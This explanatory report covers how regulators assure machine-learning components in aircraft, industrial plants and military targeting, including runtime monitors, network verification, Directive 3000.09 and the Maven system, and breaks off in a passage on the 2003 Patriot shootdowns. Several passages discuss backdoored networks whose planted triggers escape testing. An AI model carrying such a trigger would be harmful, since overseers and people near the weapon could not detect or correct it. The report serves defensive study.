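A company that wants to put a learned component into an airliner must show how often it would fail. Aviation regulators first ask what would happen if the component failed, and they require more evidence when the consequences would be more severe. In the dispute over Claude, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic had to show how often the model would fail in a weapon.

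### How severity sets the standard of evidence

Engineers sort the possible failures of an aircraft's systems into five classes. For large passenger aircraft, European and US regulators use these limits:

| Class of failure | Typical result | Highest acceptable average rate | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
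| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | A passenger's screen goes blank | No limit | E |

The failure rate applies to a whole system. Nobody calculates one for the conventional software inside it, because software does not wear out and either contains a particular mistake or does not. Its developers have to follow a stricter process instead. The DO-178C standard requires them to trace every line of code to a requirement and to meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

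The FAA's expectations also depend on the aircraft. A system whose failure could cause a loss of control would need level A on an airliner, but level D may be enough on a small drone. The agency wants companies to gain experience with learned components on small drones and experimental aircraft before using them on scheduled passenger flights.

### Why flight testing cannot show one in a billion

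Since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, a company might hope to fly the network for long enough to prove that it is safe. Suppose the component fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If engineers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given this result less than 5% of the time:

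e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The same rule applied to the test missions of an AI agent. For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, it requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years to complete those hours, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The component must also stay the same throughout testing. If the company retrains the network after 2 billion hours, it cannot simply credit those hours to the new version. Testing alone is realistic only for less severe failures. About 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to demonstrate that a component meets the limit for minor failures, and about 300,000 are enough for major ones.

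Engineers normally reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If two runway detectors each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of the failures have a common cause, such as a kind of fog missing from both sets of training pictures, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. Two networks trained on similar pictures may well share such a weakness.

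The calculation also assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker with a backdoor chooses when to use the trigger, so even 3 billion hours without a failure would be no evidence about the risk of an attack if the aircraft never encountered the trigger in that time.

### Learning assurance

The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks developers for "learning assurance". It defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements, handle data it has not seen before and stay reliable when conditions vary. EASA published the current guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024.

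Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side descends from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side climbs back up through tests of each part, each system and finally the aircraft. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), written with the avionics company Daedalean, turns the V into a W. The W has an extra peak in the middle because engineers have to verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

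The steps are roughly as follows, for an invented network that finds the runway in a camera image during an approach:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers work out what the aircraft needs from the network, for instance the position of the runway's corners to within a certain error.
2. **Operational design domain.** They define the conditions in which the network is meant to work, such as daylight, visibility above 5 km and paved runways.
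3. **Data.** They collect and label pictures that cover those conditions, and keep the test pictures apart from the training pictures.
4. **Training.** They choose the network's design and settings, record them, and train it.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** They measure how well it does on unseen pictures and on deliberately disturbed ones.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's processor.
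7. **Verification of the implementation.** They test the converted model and combine it with the software around it.
8. **Independent checks.** They verify the data and the learning process independently, then test the network and the complete system against their requirements.

The seventh step would have helped the army with its surveillance drone because it addresses the problem that arose when the packaging company compressed the model.

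The operational design domain describes the conditions in which a learned component must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that it also guides which data developers select, collect and prepare, and is a key part of their argument to the regulator. Suppose a network that detects runways has to handle four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, six runway surfaces and ten ranges of distance. There are 1,200 combinations of these conditions, so 50 pictures of each would require 60,000 pictures. A million pictures collected from the web might still include none of a wet concrete runway at dusk.

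Test data also limits how precisely anyone can know the error rate. With m independent test pictures and an observed error rate r̂, the true rate r satisfies, with 95% confidence,

r ≤ r̂ + √(ln 20 ÷ 2m)

With 10,000 pictures, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. By this formula, developers need about 1.5 million pictures to cut it to 0.1 points. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 36,000 in an hour, but consecutive pictures are nearly identical and do not count as separate tests. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the test set.

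EASA accepts that the process is not ready for the most dangerous functions. At first, it will approve components trained on labelled data only if none of their parts needs assurance level A or B, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For components that learn from unlabelled data, the highest level allowed is D. Companies also may not lower the assurance level of parts inside a learned component, although in conventional systems they can sometimes justify doing so by adding an independent backup.

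EASA also grades systems by their authority. At Level 1, the system helps a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions itself, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person supervises from a distance or not at all. This scale is separate from the severity of a failure, since a system that only advises a pilot can still contribute to a crash if the pilot follows bad advice. EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants applicants to show that the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

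### Rules still in draft

None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal sets out a generic framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply that framework in each field of aviation. When EASA summarised its recent work for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed only the first proposal.

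EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and symbolic AI, which works from written rules and facts.

The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned components that stay fixed in service, because those regulations require a company to show that a system performs its function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. There is no agreed way to show this for a neural network, so the FAA settles the criteria case by case with each company, in a document called an issue paper. It plans to turn the common points into general guidance. In July 2024 it thought that shared international methods for highly critical components might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

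The FAA is exploring a method with NASA that would replace line-by-line tracing with an argument about three properties. Intent means that the developers have correctly described what the system should do. Correctness means that it does this in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A backdoored network illustrates the difficulty, because it may satisfy the other two properties in every test and still contain a behaviour that no requirement calls for.

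Both regulators want to rely on an industry standard when one is ready. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce it. The standard, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is meant to cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. Its first edition focuses on models that learn from labelled data before they enter service.

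EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard that August. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish it in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development. The committee's page at EUROCAE gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is published, a company has no agreed standard of this kind to follow and has to negotiate with the regulator over much of the evidence it provides.

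### Models with unknown training data

Learning assurance is difficult for a company that starts from somebody else's model, because it depends on evidence that the training data were correct, complete and representative. EASA states that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it", and suggests that regulators ask how the developers selected, labelled and protected their datasets. The aerial-imagery firm that fine-tuned the drone's detector could answer these questions about its own 40,000 pictures, but not about the millions used to train the base model.

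EASA's guidance lets a company reuse a trained model after comparing the old and new purposes, operating conditions and performance requirements, and checking that adequate technical documentation exists. The model card that usually comes with open weights would rarely be enough documentation. The FAA has no detailed position on bought-in models. It proposes an industry standard for validating some algorithms as black boxes, from their inputs and outputs alone, but has given no date for it.

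A company in this position could build its own test set and show that the finished network performs well throughout the operational design domain. If a failure of the function would be minor, a regulator might reasonably accept that evidence, especially with a good monitor. If a failure would be severe, the evidence would be too weak, because the network could still contain a backdoor. The company could also train a network from random weights on data it controls, which costs more but leaves fewer unanswered questions.

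Language models are more likely to enter aviation as office tools than as parts of an aircraft. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer who checks every step can therefore use a hosted model to draft a maintenance procedure without having to prove much about the model. The same model would need qualification if it inspected X-ray images of engine parts and nobody looked at the ones it passed.

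### Models that keep learning in service

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes while in use. Nobody can approve each version of a system that changes from flight to flight, so the company would have to show that the learning itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research problem that is likely to take more than three years, and says it may require new rules, such as constant performance monitoring or repeated certification.

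EASA's Issue 02 likewise deals with models whose weights are frozen when the regulator approves them. The 2026 draft adds reinforcement learning, but that does not necessarily change this, because a developer can train a network by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

In the meantime, an operator can record data in service, retrain the model on the ground and submit a new version. The drone could not then adapt to the desert on its own during a mission, nor could an opponent train it to make mistakes by showing it misleading vehicles.

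### A simple monitor as a backup

When nobody can fully verify a network, engineers can put it under the control of a system they can verify, an approach called runtime assurance. The network proposes an action, a monitor checks whether the aircraft would stay within safe limits, and a simple backup takes over if it would not.

Take an invented system that uses a camera and a network to steer an aircraft along a taxiway, much like the one that researchers tested in DARPA's assurance programmes. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line. A separate satellite receiver measures its distance from the line, d, with an error e of up to 1 metre. The backup brakes the aircraft to a stop within t = 3 seconds, during which it may drift sideways at up to v = 0.5 metres per second. The monitor has to act as soon as

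d + vt + e ≥ 5

or, with these numbers, when the measured distance reaches 2.5 metres. Engineers can write that rule in a few lines of code, trace it to a requirement and test it by conventional methods. They do not need to know why the network drifted. It might have met an unusual shadow or a planted trigger.

The monitor must not depend on the same camera as the network. If fog causes the network to misjudge the aircraft's position and the monitor uses the same image, both will wrongly show the aircraft on the line. The limit must also allow for normal variation in steering, or the system will keep stopping aircraft unnecessarily and crews will want to turn it off.

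The FAA wants research to answer three questions about this approach: whether the designers built the monitor correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why, if the backup is safe, it isn't used all the time. The last question is easy to answer for taxiing, because a system that always brakes is safe but never gets the aircraft to the runway. The backup is harder to design for flight, because an aircraft cannot stop and wait in the air.

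A monitor also has to be very reliable. If the network steers dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to correct one in 10,000 of those errors, the aircraft leaves the taxiway once in 10 million hours, which would meet the limit for a hazardous failure. To meet the limit for a catastrophic failure, the monitor and backup could miss no more than one error in a million. That rate is too low to establish by trial, so the case for the monitor has to rest on its simplicity.

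Some tasks have no simple monitor. A program can easily check that a drone has stayed inside its permitted area, or that a weapon is not pointing at friendly troops whose position is known. But to check that the vehicle in a picture is a lorry and not a school bus, the monitor would have to recognise vehicles itself, and would need the same sort of evidence as the network.

### What mathematicians proved about collision-avoidance networks

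Collision avoidance is the best-known case in which researchers have proved that a neural network has some property for every input. The FAA notes that the latest standards for these systems, known as ACAS X, have already replaced rules based on chosen scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, uses the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft to select one of five advisories: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

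An early prototype stored its answers in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network covered one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reached the same height. It had five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units each and five outputs, with about 13,000 weights in total.

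*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to prove statements about these networks. The method relies on each unit computing max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so once we know which of the two happens in each unit, the network is a set of linear equations.

Suppose, for example, that a network has one input x, between 1 and 2, and two units, h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3). Its output is h₁ + 5h₂. In this range 2x − 1 is always positive and x − 3 is always negative, so h₂ is 0 and the output is 2x − 1, which lies between 1 and 3. This proves that the output never exceeds 4 for any of the infinitely many inputs in the range, without testing any of them.

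In a real network, many units can be in either of two cases. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. The program therefore uses the limits on the inputs to work out which case applies to as many units as it can, and tries both cases for a unit only when it has to.

With this method, Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks would never output "no action" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within specified ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network broke a rule about how its advice should follow from the previous advice. Some of the checks did not finish in the time allowed. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had handled.

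Such a proof shows only that the network gives the right kind of answer at one moment, when its inputs are correct. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of answers and on how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once, and another aircraft that only flew straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found encounters in which the networks steered the drone into a collision. Their result concerns the experimental networks, not the collision-avoidance systems in service.

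In 2021, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues proposed combining proof with a backup. The aircraft would use a network wherever its answers provably agreed with the approved table, and keep only the parts of the table needed for the remaining cases. This would save most of the memory without relying on unverified answers.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. In an annual competition, the best entries now settle nearly all the standard ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. Some can also handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove something much weaker for those networks, for example that no brightness change below a set size will alter the label of one particular picture, which leaves all other pictures uncovered.

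*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a US project for regulators that ran from 2021 to 2024 and reviewed current verification methods. It describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance and autonomous flight control, but concludes that it is still unclear how to certify them with confidence.

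The drone's detector has a hundred million weights, about 7,700 times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks. Its size makes it harder to verify, but the main obstacle is that nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a lorry, so there is no complete statement for a program to prove. For the collision-avoidance networks, "an aircraft directly ahead and approaching" is a range of numbers, and a program can check every point in it.

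### AI in power plants and waterworks

Industrial plants have no equivalent of EASA's process for learned components. The closest is guidance on operational technology, the computers that measure and control physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and valves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with two other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

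CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because they can make up plausible but false information and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions.

The agencies are less restrictive about other learned components. They place small predictive models close to the machinery, where the models can detect an overheating bearing or balance a load. Language models typically belong in the business network, working on data that the plant has exported. The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who hijacked the language model would have no direct route to the valves.

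CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for switching in advance and include the new ways AI can fail in their safety procedures. They should also limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and be careful even when a person is involved, since a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

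At a hypothetical waterworks, a learned model might adjust the chlorine dose every minute to save chemicals. A conventional controller would reject any dose outside limits set by the plant's engineers. It would take over if the model's output came late, or if a separate sensor showed the wrong chlorine level for five minutes. If the controller failed too, staff would set the dose by hand. Like the taxiway monitor, this safeguard works because the safe range, here of chlorine levels, is easy to define and measure.

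Manual control is a fallback only if people can still do it. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. The waterworks would be wise to run on manual control for a few hours every month, even though doing so wastes some chlorine.

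False alarms can tire the same operators, who may stop investigating alarms before a real one arrives. The agencies ask plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a site has 40 generators, each of which fails about once every four years, and a model checks each one daily. If the model catches 9 of the year's 10 failures and wrongly flags 1% of checks on healthy generators, the staff will receive about 146 false alarms and 9 real ones that year.

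### What plants should demand from vendors

Plant owners may not even know that they have bought a model, because manufacturers increasingly build AI into their equipment. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise owners to negotiate the following:

- a full description of the AI features in the product, with a list of its software components;
- information on where the models come from and where they run;
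- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action;
- control over how the vendor uses the plant's data, including for training;
- a way to run the product on site without a constant connection to the vendor;
- the ability to turn AI features on and off.

The last two concern who can change or withdraw a model. A pump that keeps working with its AI switched off leaves the owner much less exposed to a bad update, a bankrupt supplier or a government order than one that needs its maker's servers. The duty to report bad advice is broader than the usual duty to report security flaws, because a model can give dangerous advice without being attacked.

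The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial plants, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards these plants require. They set no failure rates or levels of evidence, so the guidance does not tell an engineer how much testing a chlorine model needs. The guidance is also voluntary. A large electricity company can probably insist on most of the list, but a small waterworks buying two pumps may have to choose between a current version with AI it cannot switch off and older pumps without it.

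## Human review of targeting: the case for making it mandatory and the evidence that it works

No simple monitor can check whether the vehicle in a picture is a lorry or a school bus, so armed forces usually have a person do it. In human review, a person examines a model's output and approves it before it takes effect. In targeting, the reviewer confirms the target before anyone fires. The Pentagon says its forces always do this for critical decisions, but its written rules do not require it, and reviewers have performed badly in several experiments.

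### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the wording of both the 2012 and 2023 versions as ambiguous. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks, which gave officials a reason to keep it.

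The vagueness has a practical purpose. The captain of a ship under missile attack has no time to approve every shot, so exercises judgement by deciding when to switch on the automatic defences. The directive does, however, require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input.

Much depends on whether the directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Suppose the army arms its surveillance drone. If an operator marks four lorries on a road and the drone attacks only those, it is semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last kilometre by itself. If the operator tells it to attack any military lorry it finds in the valley, it is autonomous, because it selects its own targets once activated. The directive states that a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group of targets.

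Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. On the second occasion the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests under realistic conditions, including enemy action, have assessed how the weapon performs;
- trained operators can understand its displays and switch its functions on and off;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures;
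- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review but must still undergo testing and legal review. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking incoming objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

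The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The two kinds of drone in the example may differ only in an order or a software setting.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if an update changes its algorithms so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. When the aerial-imagery firm retrains the drone's detector, the army has to compare the two versions in tests to know whether the drone needs a new review.

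The directive also does not bind the CIA, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes, and it excludes systems that are not weapons. A program that recommends targets for ordinary bombs therefore probably escapes senior review, however much it influences what they hit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Outsiders also know little about how strictly officials apply the review, because the Pentagon has rarely discussed which weapons went through it (DefenseScoop, 2026).

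### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), says AI systems must be reliable and controllable but does not specify what the new directive should require of a human reviewer. The deadline was 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

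A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a fast rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job included updating the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but also thought Congress could usefully write into law that humans decide on the use of force.

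The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

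Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Another official told NOTUS that the directive itself maintains this. But the 2023 text sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, so it does not guarantee that a human is always in the loop. That may well be current practice, but the Pentagon could drop a practice more easily than a law.

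MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security. This gives a contractor's programmer a much clearer duty to check a model's output than the Pentagon gives an officer who uses a model to select a target.

Congress may narrow the difference. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which would write the senior review into law and require that people be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and keep a central collection of failures and near misses. The draft still does not define "appropriate" levels of judgement. The House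 version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators are still working on a joint text.

### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

American law addresses human control of nuclear weapons, but only as a statement of policy. Under section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Senate draft for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

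There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, though governments have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

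Over 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian report based partly on the Guardian's coverage, says that Russia dragged out the talks and the United States did not support binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the result a missed opportunity. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but they do not explicitly require a person to approve each target.

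### The case for making review mandatory

The most common argument for mandatory human review concerns responsibility. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, who must use judgement about the particular attack to carry them out. Somebody who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. The ICRC holds that it is difficult to comply with the law when a weapon's effects are this hard to predict and limit. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups also warn that such weapons erode accountability for unlawful killings. Senator Gillibrand made the moral version of this argument, telling NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

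The Pentagon agrees that the operator and the chain of command are responsible, not the software. It disagrees with the campaigners about whether a person must also decide on each target. A commander can accept responsibility for a hundred strikes in advance without considering whether each one is lawful.

Supporters also expect a person to catch mistakes that a model cannot, because the model has only its inputs and what it learned in training. An analyst may know that a school has moved into a former barracks, or may call a unit that can see the building.

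The most relevant argument for the supply chain is that human review limits the harm from a model nobody could verify. If a drone's detector contains a backdoor that makes it label a bus a "military lorry" when a certain patch is on the roof, a reviewer who looks at the bus through another sensor will not be fooled by the patch. The army does not need to know who planted the backdoor, or even that it exists. A reviewer can also halt the system after two or three strange recommendations, whereas an unsupervised weapon might repeat the error until it ran out of ammunition. Both safeguards require the reviewer to have some way of knowing that the label is wrong.

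### Speed, workload and nominal approval

Opponents of a strict rule reply that a person is too slow. They are plainly right when the threat is a salvo of missiles, and the directive's exemptions for defensive systems reflect this. Jamming creates a similar problem, because an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot approve anything. The operator can still choose specific targets before launch, but cannot send the drone new information if something changes afterwards.

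The argument for skipping review to save time is much weaker when the target is a building. An ammunition depot will normally be in the same place in an hour, and planners can use that hour to check that it is a depot. An exemption for any attack where speed is useful would cover nearly all attacks, so a mandatory rule would need a narrower test, such as whether waiting for review would probably lead to deaths.

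Workload is a harder objection. If a model recommends 5,000 targets a day and ten reviewers each work eight hours, they have just under a minute for each target. The army can hire more reviewers or accept fewer recommendations, but either choice reduces the advantage it bought the model for, and a commander under attack will feel pressure to do neither.

Overloaded reviewers may approve targets without properly checking them. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said that in Gaza they often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom a model had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. They said they did this although they knew the model was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

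Nominal approval can be worse than none. Commanders may authorise more strikes because they believe somebody has checked the targets, and a reviewer who had no real chance of spotting an error may get the blame for it. Supporters of mandatory review can fairly answer that this is a reason to improve the review, but a law that only required a person to approve each target would achieve very little.

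### The Maven Smart System

The best-known test of these arguments is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding targets and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes the system as a single screen on which users can identify targets, compare ways of attacking them and follow the results. Palantir, an American data company, is the main software contractor. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

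Units differ in how they use it, but a target usually passes through these stages:

1. Satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports send data to Maven.
2. Vision models mark objects that might be targets. Language models help users work through the data, although public accounts are vague about which tasks they perform.
3. A targeter accepts or dismisses each possible target.
4. Other staff compare it with further intelligence, check it against lists of protected sites and match it with a weapon.
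5. A commander with the necessary authority approves the strike.

People therefore make decisions at the third and fifth stages, and should check at the fourth. The later decisions depend on the earlier ones. If the targeter accepts a doubtful object after a glance, the commander sees it as a target that a colleague has already confirmed.

Public figures on accuracy are old. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson wrote in *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. Later models may well be much better, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a comparable test of them. The figures also don't measure how often targeters accepted Maven's wrong answers, which is what matters for review.

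*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reported that with Maven about 20 people in the same corps could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps hoped to make 1,000 good decisions on targets in an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) says Manson has since reported that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that adding language models, including Claude, raised the number of targets it could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000. The daily figures describe capacity, and far fewer targets may lead to strikes.

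Manson also describes an artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of the system but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had chosen the targets. His experience shows that a person can be present at the right stage, with the power to refuse, and contribute almost nothing, though one case does not show how common this is.

### What is established about Maven in 2026

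Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report from March, says that American forces had used Maven in the recent strikes on Iran and that the deputy defence secretary had called its integration crucial. In September, a Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Many of them probably never handle a target, because the Pentagon also uses Maven for work such as logistics and budgeting.

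Early in the war, American forces hit a school in the city of Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reports that the military had listed the school as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. No public evidence shows whether Maven or Claude recommended the school, or what information the people who approved the strike had.

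| Statement about 2026 | How well established |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 personnel use Maven | A Pentagon official said so publicly |
| US forces used it in strikes on Iran | Reported by Infostart |
| Maven can process 5,000 targets a day | Reported by Manson |
| Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war | Reported by NOTUS, without a public account of what Claude did |
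| A person approves every target | Stated by the Pentagon and Palantir, without public records to confirm it |
| An AI error caused the strike on the school | Not established |

Advocates of Maven say it makes strikes more accurate and so protects civilians. Namir Shabibi investigated the system's early years for the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence for this claim (*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, 2026). The companion article for Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), covers Somalia, where strikes and civilian deaths rose after Maven arrived.

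That rise does not prove that Maven caused harm. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, which summarises the investigation, notes that changes in policy also contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven, but the Pentagon has not published the data. The Somalia case does show that the advocates' claim still lacks support.

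The investigation also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's vision software detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack, in which the friends were killed and the labourer lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If this account is right, a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the attack, because the software correctly detected a vehicle and a person wrongly decided that it was a threat.

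### What the Patriot inquiries found

The Patriot air-defence system is a better-documented case of human review under pressure. In the 2003 Iraq war, its software classified objects by applying fixed rules, not machine learning, to features such as speed and flight path, and the crew could accept the classification or hold fire.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault on board.

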